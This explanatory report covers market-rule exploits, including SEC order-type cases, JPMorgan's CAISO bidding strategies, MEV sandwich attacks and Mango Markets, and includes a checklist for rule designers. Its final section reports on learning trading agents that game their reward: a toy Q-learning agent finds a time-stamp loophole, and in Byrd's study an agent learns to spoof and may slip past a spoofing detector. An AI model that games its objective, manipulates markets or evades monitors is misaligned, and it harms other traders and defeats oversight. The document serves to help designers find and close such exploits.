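The exchanges had also breached an earlier order. In October 2011, after two systems incidents, the SEC ordered both to stop violating the same two sections. Direct Edge had started sending SEC staff draft descriptions of its price sliding in July 2011 but took three more years to file a final version.

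EDGA and EDGX, which BATS owned by then, paid $14 million to the US Treasury in a settlement. The SEC (2015) said the penalty was its largest against an exchange and the case was its first mainly about order types.

The Exchange Act also forbids exchange rules that permit unfair discrimination between customers. The SEC cited this requirement in its order but did not find that Hide Not Slide breached it.

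### The same order type, now approved

The SEC had already approved Hide Not Slide by the time of the settlement, having accepted a rewritten EDGX rulebook on October 29, 2014 and a matching one for EDGA on November 13. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2014) shows that little had to change. Hide Not Slide remained the default on EDGA, and the rules now explained its ranking price and when it received a new time stamp. The new text reduced the standalone order types to seven and turned most other features, including price sliding, into instructions that a trader attaches to an order.

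The SEC found the sliding instructions consistent with the Act because they should prevent members from displaying orders that lock the market, and it added that other exchanges offered similar instructions. Direct Edge had to explain why a Hide Not Slide order should come ahead of a Price Adjust order even after a period when the Hide Not Slide order could not trade at its full price. It answered that Hide Not Slide orders usually had more aggressive prices, which it wanted to encourage, and that traders on EDGA got Price Adjust only if they asked for it. The SEC received no comment letters on the EDGA proposal.

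The SEC approved Hide Not Slide in November and penalised the exchanges in January for having run it without an accurate description. This is the clearest evidence that the offence was failing to describe the order type accurately, not offering it.

The settlement also changed how the two exchanges create order types. Within 30 days they had to adopt written procedures for recording who asked for a new order type and why, and for estimating how much traders would use it and how it would affect the market. Staff had to give all members and the public the same information. For three years, each exchange's chief executive had to certify that the rules described every order type.

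If the SEC found a gap during those three years, it could make the exchange pay for an independent review. The reviewer would check whether the rulebook explained how each order type interacts with the others "in the full range of potential order book and execution scenarios". This test is much stricter than checking that every order type has an entry, and any rule designer could adopt it before launch.

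### The charges against UBS

UBS paid a little under $14.5 million: a $12 million penalty, $2.24 million in surrendered gains and about $236,000 in interest. The SEC (2015) described the penalty as its largest against an alternative trading system. The charges fell into several groups, and not all of them depended on secrecy.

UBS broke Rule 612 by accepting and ranking hundreds of millions of orders priced in fractions of a cent. The rule forbids this even if the venue fully discloses it.

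The SEC based the disclosure charges on section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids obtaining money in the sale of securities through a false statement or misleading omission about something important. These charges covered PrimaryPegPlus and the restriction on high-frequency traders.

UBS had also filed incomplete and inconsistent reports with the SEC. It told the SEC that the pool had no subscriber manual, although it was sending one to many subscribers. These filings were confidential at the time, so accurate ones would have informed the regulator but not the traders.

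The SEC also charged UBS over access to its dark pool. A dark pool that handles at least 5% of the trading in a stock in four of the previous six months must set written standards for access to its services and apply them fairly. UBS reached this threshold in at most four stocks, for five months of 2011. Reserving the restriction for its own algorithm clients was unlawful in those stocks, while in all others the SEC objected only to the failure to disclose it.

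The remaining charges concerned missing records and confidentiality. UBS had given 103 employees, mostly in information technology, live access to subscribers' orders although their jobs did not require it. The settlement contained no undertakings like those of EDGA and EDGX. Since July 2012, UBS had already been sending every subscriber any change to the manual.

### Why the trading firms were not charged

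High-frequency firms had asked for Hide Not Slide, helped shape it and used it. The SEC did not charge them or name them in its order. The laws it relied on help explain why. The exchange is the party that must file its rules and follow them. Rule 612 applies to the venue or broker that receives a sub-penny order. The disclosure charge against UBS concerned what it had told its own customers.

A firm that only sent an order through a feature the venue offered had broken none of these provisions. The SEC made no finding about whether the firms knew that the filed rules were wrong, and it did not order them to give up any profits.

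### Later cases against the New York Stock Exchange

In March 2018, three exchanges in the NYSE group paid $14 million to settle five matters. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (2018) covers a trading outage, a mistaken trading halt, inadequate backup systems and auction price limits that the rules did not mention. Only the fifth matter concerned order types, and the SEC did not divide the penalty among the five.

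That matter arose from two features that were harmless on their own. Brokers on the exchange floor could use a pegging order, which followed the best price within a range the broker chose. If the best price was outside the range, the order moved to the nearest price inside it where another order was waiting. In 2008 NYSE added fully hidden orders, and pegging orders could follow those too.

Suppose the best bid is $20.00 and a broker's pegging order may bid at most $19.95. The highest displayed bid within its range is $19.92, but there is a hidden bid at $19.95. The pegging order appears at $19.95, where the exchange's data feed had shown no bids. Its owner could infer that there was a hidden bid at that price, but not its size.

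In 2013 a trader complained that displayed orders kept joining his hidden ones. NYSE staff investigated, found that the system was working as specified, and closed the matter. Under the published rules, a pegging order would move to the "next available best-priced interest", but the rules did not make clear that this included hidden orders. The SEC found that the exchange had breached section 19(b)(1) starting in 2013, when it learned of the problem, even though nothing indicated that anyone had deliberately exploited it.

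NYSE and NYSE American filed clearer rules in November 2014. The SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve the NYSE American version, and both exchanges withdrew their proposals. In March 2015 they proposed instead that pegging orders would no longer follow hidden ones, and the SEC approved the change. The duty to disclose thus led the exchanges to change the design, not just describe it better, as had happened with Hide Not Slide.

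| Venue and year | Main finding about order handling | What happened to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| EDGA and EDGX, 2015 | Filed rules did not describe three sliding instructions | Hide Not Slide approved with a fuller description |
| UBS, 2015 | Illegal sub-penny orders | PrimaryPegPlus withdrawn in 2011 |
| UBS, 2015 | Undisclosed restriction on high-frequency traders | Disclosed to all subscribers in 2012 |
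| NYSE and NYSE American, 2018 | Rules did not explain that pegging orders could reveal hidden ones | Redesigned in 2015 |

The duty to follow filed rules also applies to accidents. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) imposed a $9 million penalty because NYSE had failed to run opening auctions for 2,824 stocks on January 24, 2023. Staff had left a backup system running overnight, which caused the main system to treat the auctions as already complete. NYSE's rules required an auction in each stock, so the failure breached section 19(g)(1). NYSE had also failed to monitor whether its auctions were running, which violated a separate regulation on exchanges' systems. As in the order-type cases, the respondent was the venue.

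### The investors' lawsuit

The penalties went to the Treasury, so traders who had lost their places in the queue received nothing from them. The city of Providence and other investors sued seven exchanges, including Direct Edge, to recover their losses under section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, the main federal ban on securities fraud. As Judge Furman described the case in *City of Providence, Rhode Island v. BATS Global Markets, Inc*, they alleged that the exchanges had sold fast data feeds, server space close to the exchange and complex order types to high-frequency firms without fully disclosing the effects on everyone else.

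Furman dismissed the claims in 2015. He held that the exchanges had absolute immunity from lawsuits over their work as regulators of their own markets and that, in any case, the complaint did not describe a fraud. In *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets, Inc* (2017), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, denied the exchanges immunity and held that the investors had adequately alleged manipulative or deceptive conduct.

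The investors then had to prove that they had been harmed. In 2019 Furman let the case continue but warned them that this might be difficult. By 2022 each investor needed evidence of at least one trade on which it had lost money because of the exchanges' products. General evidence that high-frequency trading costs investors billions was not enough, because it did not show harm on every trade. Their expert had examined only fourteen trades, none of them on four of the seven exchanges, and Furman excluded his analysis for the reasons given earlier. Furman also noted that the investors were suing the exchanges, although their evidence was of harm by high-frequency firms.

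After the investors withdrew their appeals, the exchanges asked the court to erase parts of its earlier rulings, including the whole 2019 decision. Judge Furman refused in July 2022 (Furman, 2022). The case ended without a decision on whether the exchanges had deceived anyone. It showed how much harder it is for investors to sue than for the SEC to act, because the SEC could penalise EDGA and EDGX for creating a risk that members would misunderstand their orders, without tracing a loss to any particular trade.

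### If the rule is fully disclosed

Suppose an AI agent reads an exchange's rulebook and finds a profitable combination of instructions that nobody intended. The charges in the order-type cases would mostly not apply if the exchange had described each instruction accurately, obtained SEC approval for the text, and followed it. They would also be hard to bring against the agent's owner, who never had a duty to file anything. The owner could still face a manipulation charge if the agent deceived other traders, but proving intent would be difficult too.

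The settlements may even have made such an agent's work easier, because an exchange that must describe every order type in detail produces a more reliable text to search.

One view is that this outcome is acceptable, because everyone can read the same rules and adapt. Hide Not Slide supports this view, because any trader who knew about it could cancel out the advantage by selecting it at no extra charge. Filing rules with the SEC also gives the agency a chance to stop a bad one, as the NYSE case shows. Punishing a trader for following an approved rule would leave other traders unsure which rules they could rely on. AI can also read rulebooks for a pension fund's broker as well as for a high-frequency firm.

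The opposing view is that publishing a text helps little if few people can work out its consequences. The trader who complained to NYSE found the problem by watching his own orders in the data feed, and the exchange's staff had to investigate before they could explain it.

Another trap in EDGA's 2014 rulebook is the amended Post Only instruction, which lets an order trade immediately when this is at least as profitable as waiting. EDGA paid takers and charged makers, so trading immediately was always more profitable. As Direct Edge told the SEC, a Post Only order would therefore always trade immediately against any available match. This is the opposite of what the name suggests, and a reader could work it out only by combining the rulebook with the fee schedule.

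Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 versions of a single order and 524,800 pairings of two versions, although exchanges forbid many combinations. Few brokers could check them all by hand. An automated agent could test far more, and its owner would have no reason to publish what it found.

Disclosure also fails when other traders understand the rule but cannot usefully adapt to it. If UBS had offered PrimaryPegPlus to everyone, traders could have kept outbidding one another by fractions of a cent. A high-frequency firm that learned of the UBS restriction could leave the pool but could not get the same protection for its own orders.

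Disclosure is therefore enough when anyone who learns of a rule can easily use it the same way and the advantage disappears once everybody does. Other exploits require a change to the rule itself, which takes time. EDGA and EDGX each waited about three and a half months for approval after filing their new rules, and NYSE took until 2015 to fix a problem it had learned about in 2013. A firm sending millions of orders a day could profit from an exploit throughout such a delay without breaking any of the rules that the SEC enforced in these cases.

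## Which rules to check first: cases from electricity and crypto markets

Single exploits in electricity and cryptocurrency markets have earned tens of millions of dollars, in one case within 12 seconds, while a better place in a stock exchange's queue earns a fraction of a cent a share. US authorities also pursued the traders in these markets, but the SEC did not pursue the firms that used Hide Not Slide.

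### How JPMorgan profited from uneconomic power plants

Grid operators run the wholesale electricity markets in California and the Midwest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each operator's rulebook, known as a tariff. Power plants offer electricity in an auction the day before delivery, and a second market adjusts the resulting schedule on the day of delivery.

Plants normally receive the market price. If the operator schedules a plant and the market price turns out to be lower than the owner's bid, the operator covers the difference with a "make-whole" payment. If a plant bid $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the market price is $30, the operator adds $20. The payment is meant to keep owners who bid in good faith from losing money when the operator schedules their plants. But FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains that the formula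 used the owner's bid, not what the plant cost to run.

JPMorgan gained the rights to several old gas-fired plants in California when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The rent was about $170 million a year, and the plants usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35. To gain experience, JPMorgan also took over two units at Huntington Beach in January 2010. It tried various ways of bidding them for eight months, but the California operator, CAISO, rarely used the units and they lost money. In September, JPMorgan began using a bid that worked.

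The bid for one of these units had three parts:

1. JPMorgan asked $8,199 an hour for the unit's minimum output of 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh. This was twice the estimated cost and the most the tariff allowed.
2. For any output above the minimum, up to about 225 MWh, it offered to pay CAISO $30 per MWh to take the electricity. This brought the average price at full output down to about $19, so CAISO's software often scheduled the unit well above its minimum.
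3. The next day, JPMorgan offered to buy back everything above the minimum at slightly more than the likely market price. CAISO often accepted and ran the unit at its minimum.

One factor in the make-whole formula measured how much of its scheduled output above the minimum a plant had delivered. When JPMorgan bought all of that output back, the factor fell to zero. This largely removed the minus-$30 bids from the calculation and let JPMorgan collect its full asking price for the minimum output as well as the market revenue from the same electricity.

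A simplified hour shows the effect, assuming a market price of $32 on both days:

| | Market revenue deducted | Formula as CAISO applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue for 91 MWh | $2,912 | $2,912 |
| Make-whole payment | $5,287 | $8,199 |
| Total received | $8,199 | $11,111 |
| Estimated running cost | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Profit before rent | $4,099 | $7,011 |

The tariff let JPMorgan ask for twice its costs, so it would have profited even under a correct formula, but the error made the profit much larger.

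The real figures follow the same pattern. On September 22, 2010, one unit earned $71,962 from the market and cost $106,567 to run, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two Huntington Beach units earned $21.9 million from the market, cost $29.5 million to run and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, for a profit of $27 million before rent. According to an estimate in an internal spreadsheet, similar bids across all the California plants could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018, after rent.

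### Bids that used the plants' physical limits

FERC's investigators examined twelve bidding strategies. Several combined high bids with rules that protect machinery. Large plants cannot change their output instantly, and some must run for a minimum number of hours once started. The operators' software kept within these limits even when that meant buying expensive electricity.

| Market and period | JPMorgan's bid | Limit the software respected | Result |
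|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2011 | Any price every third hour, $73 to $98 in between | Speed of changing output | $73 to $98 per MWh in the hours between |
| California, April to June 2011 | Minus $30 late in the evening, $999 from midnight to 2 a.m. | Speed of changing output | $999 per MWh while slowing down, against a market price of about $12 |
| Midwest, October 2010 | Negative prices for four hours, then $1,000 the next day | Minimum running time, which JPMorgan had raised from 4 to 20 hours | Would have earned $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas, but an operator intervened |
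| California, 2012 | Any price for one hour, high prices for the other 23 | 24-hour minimum running time | Twice the estimated cost of minimum output for 23 hours |

The midnight strategy worked because CAISO evaluated bids one day at a time. By the time it saw the $999 bid, it had already committed to running the plant until midnight. Between April 1 and June 18, 2011, JPMorgan received $17 million at market prices, $26 million in make-whole payments and $6 million for manual instructions from the operator. After $29 million in running costs, that left about $20 million before rent.

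JPMorgan tried a version of the every-third-hour strategy in the Midwest in February 2011, alternating low and high prices every hour. The Midwest operator, MISO, also kept the plant running between the cheap hours, but its system blocked make-whole payments for the hours in between, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day. An operator could therefore safely respect a plant's physical limits as long as the owner could not also charge whatever it liked for the hours those limits forced the operator to buy.

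Manual instructions created another opening, because when CAISO needed a particular plant for reliability, it typically paid the higher of the market price and the owner's bid. In 2012, after CAISO told JPMorgan it would need a plant in the coming hours, the firm raised that plant's bid from below $50 to $1,000 while the tariff still allowed changes. But other FERC-approved rules let CAISO pay only the market price under certain conditions. According to a CAISO statement in Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*, these rules prevented $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it for JPMorgan's plants.

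### Who paid, and what FERC did

Electricity buyers, and ultimately their customers, bore the cost. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and to return $124 million to California and $1 million to the Midwest. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

Most of the bids were within the limits of the tariffs. The clearest exception was the 20-hour running time, which JPMorgan's own compliance staff had called a tariff violation in an email. FERC's enforcement staff still concluded that all twelve strategies were manipulation. They reasoned that JPMorgan had made bids it expected to lose money at market prices, in order to trigger payments meant for plants that were trying to make money at those prices. Congress gave FERC broad powers against manipulation in 2005, after the energy company Enron had gamed California's market. FERC argued that no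 list of forbidden conduct could be complete, so conduct could be manipulation without breaking a specific rule.

FERC also approved five tariff changes prompted by JPMorgan's bids and let them take effect without the usual delay. The firm kept finding new loopholes, and started ten of the twelve strategies while FERC's staff were investigating.

According to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), CAISO had used a flawed make-whole calculation since April 2009, some 17 months before JPMorgan's first strategy. FERC let CAISO recover an estimated $52 million in overpayments from JPMorgan and other sellers. CAISO described the error as a misapplication of the market rule, which suggests that reading the tariff alone might not have revealed it. JPMorgan received daily reports on which bids CAISO had accepted and at what price, so it could try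 different bids and learn how the software responded.

A similar case arose in PJM, the market that covers much of the eastern United States. PJM paid "lost opportunity cost credits" to certain plants that it had scheduled but then did not run. The credits were meant to compensate plants for following PJM's plan, but they also gave plants a reason to bid differently. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2017) settled an investigation into whether GDF SUEZ Energy Marketing had shaped its bids to increase the credits it received.

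### Profiting from the order of transactions

Ethereum is a blockchain that adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order of the transactions in it and doesn't have to follow the order in which they arrived. Many pending transactions are public, so traders can see what others are about to do and pay for a better position. The profit available from choosing, adding or reordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

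A common technique is the sandwich. Many cryptocurrencies trade against a pool, a program that holds two assets and calculates a price from the amounts it holds. In the simplest design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, and a customer is about to spend $10,000 on tokens. If nobody interferes, the customer gets 9.90 tokens. But a trading bot sees the order and places one transaction before it and another after it:

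| Transaction | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends $10,000 | 1,010,000 | 990.10 | 9.90 tokens |
| Customer spends $10,000 | 1,020,000 | 980.39 | 9.71 tokens |
| Bot sells its tokens | 1,009,802 | 990.29 | $10,198 |

The bot makes $198 before fees, and the customer gets about 2% fewer tokens. Customers can set a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but the bot can use that minimum to work out how far it can push the price.

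Not all MEV harms other traders in this way. A trader who buys a token where it is cheap and immediately sells it where it is expensive also wants to be first, but this trade helps bring the two prices together. Both kinds of trader pay for position because the blockchain's priority rule allows it.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exploited the bots' sandwich trades to take about $25 million from the bots' operators. DL News calls the case against them the first criminal prosecution to centre on maximal extractable value (MEV).

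Ethereum's validators take turns proposing blocks. Most use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialist firms called builders assemble the blocks for them. A validator who could read a block before committing to it could copy or sabotage the trades inside. An intermediary called a relay therefore shows the validator only the block's header, which is a summary, and the builder's payment. The relay releases the contents after the validator has signed the header.

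The brothers ran validators of their own. According to prosecutors, they carried out their plan in three steps:

1. They offered bait, in the form of orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. Bots bought the tokens first, expecting to sell them after the brothers' purchases had raised the price.
2. When it was one of their validators' turn to propose a block, they sent the relay a signed header containing false values. The relay released the contents even though the header could not produce a valid block.
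3. They proposed a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own with sales, so the bots paid for tokens that they could not sell afterwards.

The bots' strategy depended on either all parts of a sandwich being executed or none. Builders provided that protection, but the blockchain did not enforce it. Once the brothers had the signed purchases, they could put them in another block without the rest of the sandwich.

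The trial in Manhattan lasted three weeks. Prosecutors argued that the brothers could be guilty even if they hadn't known their actions were illegal, which the defence disputed. The jury could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reports that prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as early as February 2026.

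Clarke instead acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could have influenced the decision at issue. Although the header contained false values, Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that they had no effect on how the relay behaved. Because of the bug, the check meant to protect the bots was missing, so the brothers did not need a convincing lie.

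Clarke stressed that she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks, so the criminal case appears to be over.

### The Mango Markets trade

Mango Markets was a platform for trading and borrowing cryptocurrency. It ran on smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain and carry out transactions automatically. Customers could borrow against the value of their trading positions, including profits they had not yet realised. The platform calculated those profits from the traded token's price on a few outside exchanges.

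In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used this rule to withdraw about $110 million. He opened two accounts and sold a large number of contracts on MNGO, the platform's own token, from one to the other. If the price rose, the buying account would gain what the selling account lost. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges, where so little of it traded that his purchases pushed the price up sharply.

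Suppose, in round numbers, that the contracts cover 400 million tokens and the price rises from 4 cents to 40 cents. The winning account gains $144 million on paper, and its owner can borrow other customers' deposits against that gain. The losing account owes $144 million but holds only a few million, so the owner abandons it. When the price falls back, the collateral is worth almost nothing and the deposits are gone.

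Mango's depositors bore the loss. Eisenberg later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025.

*3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) points out that Subramanian found Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans. He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. To connect the case to New York, prosecutors relied on staff in Manhattan who had helped one exchange identify his trading, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who had tried to withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto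 Fraud Case* (2025) explains that neither the staff's work nor the investor's attempted withdrawal was an essential part of Eisenberg's own conduct. Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation.

After the ruling, prosecutors could still consider refiling the commodities charges elsewhere. Civil suits by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, were pending as of May 2025, according to Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case*. Eisenberg remained in prison for an unrelated offence.

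### The defence that code is law

Both cases raised the argument that "code is law", meaning that whatever the code allows is permitted. On a platform with no operator and no terms of use, the program may be the only rule that everyone can read in advance. Traders accept that it will execute their transactions automatically and that nobody will reverse them. If a court later adds a rule about fair play, traders cannot know which profitable strategies are crimes. On this view, it is also harder to treat the sandwich bots' operators as victims, since their bots profited from the same freedom to reorder transactions.

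Prosecutors in the Peraire-Bueno case tried to supply the missing rule with an "honest validator" theory. They argued that the brothers had deceived others by joining the network as validators without acting as honest ones. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, opposed treating this as fraud in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, also filed a brief supporting acquittal.

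The main objection to the defence is that code contains its programmers' mistakes as well as their decisions. Mango's depositors had agreed to let a program lend their money against collateral, but hardly against collateral whose price the borrower had inflated minutes earlier. Few people can work out everything that published code or an exchange rulebook allows, and AI agents can now search the code for exploits.

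Neither judge adopted the defence in full. WeirFoulds, a law firm, notes that the Eisenberg ruling did not hold that people may legally do anything the code permits. Both judges asked the narrower question of whether prosecutors had proved a material misrepresentation. Wire fraud requires such a misrepresentation, and a trader who sends valid instructions to a program may never make one. Laws against manipulation can cover conduct that involves no false statement, so Subramanian could find that Eisenberg had manipulated a price and still acquit him of wire fraud.

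FERC's staff took a broader view of deception, concluding that JPMorgan's bids "falsely appeared economic" to the market software. Yet JPMorgan really would have paid $30 for each extra megawatt-hour if the market price had fallen that low, much as Eisenberg's position had the value that Mango's program calculated. The law that applied better explains the different outcomes. JPMorgan traded in a regulated market with a broad ban on manipulation, and make-whole payments had a known purpose. Clarke, by contrast, noted that the brothers' transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". JPMorgan settled, though, so no court tested FERC's reasoning in that case.

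A designer outside a regulated market should therefore not rely on criminal law to deter exploits or recover lost money. Publishing terms that forbid particular conduct may help, since the lack of such terms counted in the brothers' favour, but it will not stop an anonymous trader.

### A checklist of exposed rules

The table lists five features to check, roughly in order of priority for a designer with limited time. Formula payments come first because they can be very large and no counterparty can refuse them. In an order book, somebody must at least be willing to trade at the price, whereas CAISO had to pay whatever its formula produced. The order is a judgement based on a handful of known cases, and undetected exploits may look different.

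| Feature | What to check | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Payments set by formula | Which inputs can a participant change? Does changing them cost less than the extra payment or loan? Try negative, zero and maximum values. | JPMorgan's make-whole payments; GDF SUEZ; Mango Markets |
| Two rules written separately that interact | Can one rule force a transaction while another lets the participant set its price? Test sequences that cross midnight or any other boundary between calculations. | JPMorgan's use of running limits; pegging and hidden orders at NYSE |
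| Gaps between document and system | Does the software do what the rulebook describes, even when it receives invalid input? Does any protection depend on a check that nobody has tested? | CAISO's misapplied formula; the MEV-Boost relay; EDGA and EDGX |
| Exceptions to a general rule | Who can trigger the exception, and can they change their price once they know it will apply? | JPMorgan's $1,000 bids for manual instructions; the UBS restriction on high-frequency traders |
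| Priority rules | What is the cheapest way to get ahead, and what does the person who was overtaken lose? | Sandwich trades; PrimaryPegPlus; Hide Not Slide |

Rules with several of these features deserve the most attention. JPMorgan's first strategy relied on a payment formula that made an exception to market pricing and that CAISO had misapplied. A designer can start checking such a rule by repeating JPMorgan's calculation, taking a participant who loses money at market prices and looking for any permitted bid that makes the participant profitable overall.

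## What trading agents learn by trial and error

JPMorgan tried bids at Huntington Beach for eight months before it found one that paid. A learning agent searches for profit in much the same way, but it can make thousands of attempts in a simulator, and nobody has to suggest what to try. The agent is rewarded for profit, whether it comes from skilful trading or a loophole, so it repeats whatever makes money, including any odd sequence of orders that a badly written rule makes profitable.

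AI researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well on a written objective in a way its author did not want. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) lists it among the critical vulnerabilities of AI agents. In a market, the agent's owner writes the reward and the rule designer writes the rules, and either can leave something out. If the reward doesn't penalise manipulation, the agent may learn to manipulate the market without the owner intending it. If the agent finds a way to exploit the rules, the owner may be happy with the result, and the exploit is then a problem only for the rule designer.

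### A toy market with a faulty rule

The hypothetical exchange that lets an enlarged order keep its time stamp can serve as a toy market. In each round, the agent can do nothing, post an order for 5,000 shares at the back of the queue, or post a 1-share order early enough to reach the front. Once the small order is at the front, the agent can leave it at 1 share or enlarge it to 5,000.

At the invented values used earlier, 5,000 shares earn $12 at the front (0.24 cents each) and lose $2 at the back (0.04 cents each). Suppose also that posting the small order early costs $1 in message fees, and that a single share earns practically nothing.

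A common learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every situation. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains two of its settings: how much weight a new experience gets, and how often the agent explores instead of taking the action it currently rates best. After each action, the agent updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + best estimate in the next situation − old estimate).

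Here α is the weight on new experience. In this example, α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero. Most versions also discount future rewards slightly, but this one does not.

| Round | What the agent tries | Estimate for 5,000 shares at the back | Estimate for the 1-share order | Estimate for enlarging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 shares at the back | −$1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 1 share, left alone | −$1.00 | −$0.50 | $0 |
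| 3 | 1 share, then enlarged | −$1.00 | −$0.75 | $6.00 |
| 4 | 1 share, then enlarged | −$1.00 | $2.13 | $9.00 |
| 5 | 1 share, then enlarged | −$1.00 | $5.06 | $10.50 |

In rounds 3 and 4, the agent posts the small order only because it is exploring. It estimates the value of doing nothing at zero and the value of posting the small order at less than zero. During round 4, the high estimate for enlarging the order raises the estimate for posting it, and posting becomes the agent's preferred opening move. With more repetition, the estimates approach $11 for posting the small order and $12 for enlarging it.

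The agent found the exploit without being given any description of time stamps. If the exchange gave enlarged orders a new time stamp, enlarging an order would lose $2, and the same program would learn to do nothing.

This exploit takes only two steps. An exploit that required five particular actions in a row, with ten actions to choose from each time, would come up about once in 100,000 random attempts. An agent would find it much faster if some of the earlier steps brought a small reward on their own.

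### A trader that discovered spoofing

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent rewarded only for profit would learn to spoof the other traders in a simulated stock market. Ten of those 1,010 traders imitated high-frequency firms and predicted short-term price moves from the orders waiting in the book, which made them easy to mislead. The rest traded on private valuations of the stock.

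The learning agent could buy a fixed number of shares immediately, bid slightly below the current price, cancel its open orders, replace its bid with a new one, sell everything it owned, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

A spoofer in this market buys shares and then places large bids just below the best price. The fast traders mistake the bids for real demand and push the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the bids. Byrd trained a neural network to recognise this pattern in sequences of 20 actions, using examples from a hand-coded spoofer. In a test on about 520,000 new sequences, the detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

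After only ten simulated days of training, the learning agent behaved much like the hand-coded spoofer:

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, honest | $517 | 0.000 |
| Hand-coded, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning, could only buy, sell or do nothing | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning, all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learning, smaller reward for suspicious trades | $19,987 | 0.072 |
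| Learning, steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The $61,764 figure is for bids of 2,500 shares. With other sizes, the agent averaged between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders accepted bids that the agent was about to cancel.

The most useful comparison for a rule designer is between the two unguided learning agents. They had the same learning method and goal, but only the one that could place and cancel waiting bids learned to spoof.

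Nothing in the reward referred to spoofing, so in that sense the discovery was unprompted. But Byrd had already used hand-coded strategies to check that these six actions made spoofing profitable. Spoofing also exploits other traders' predictions more than an exchange's rules. The experiment therefore shows that trial and error can find a profitable sequence of actions that the reward didn't specify, but it doesn't directly test whether an agent can discover a rule exploit.

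In the last two versions in the table, Byrd used the detector to discourage spoofing, and concluded that these agents made good profits without spoofing. That conclusion is uncertain, because both agents still earned about forty times as much as the honest ones, and the fast traders still lost about $85,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 when the learning agent could not place or cancel bids. An agent that avoids a detector may have found a harmful pattern that the detector doesn't recognise, and Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can't discourage such patterns.

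### Making money by moving the price

Byrd's agent needed other traders to misread its orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market without such victims, where the price simply responds to each trade by a formula. A purchase of v shares permanently raises the price by

θ × v^δ,

and a sale lowers it in the same way. The constant θ sets the size of the effect. In their simulations δ was 0.1, so a trade of five shares moved the price only slightly more than a trade of one.

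An invented example shows why this is dangerous. A share initially costs $100, and each one-share purchase raises the price by one cent. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, then sells them in two blocks of five. Each trade happens at the price left by the previous one. Each trade also has a temporary cost that rises with the square of its size, from 0.6 cents for one share to 15 cents for five.

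| | Effect proportional to size (δ = 1) | Effect nearly independent of size (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for ten shares | $1,000.45 | $1,000.45 |
| Price drop after the first block of five | 5 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Received for ten shares | $1,000.75 | $1,000.94 |
| Trading costs | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Result | Loss of $0.06 | Profit of $0.13 |

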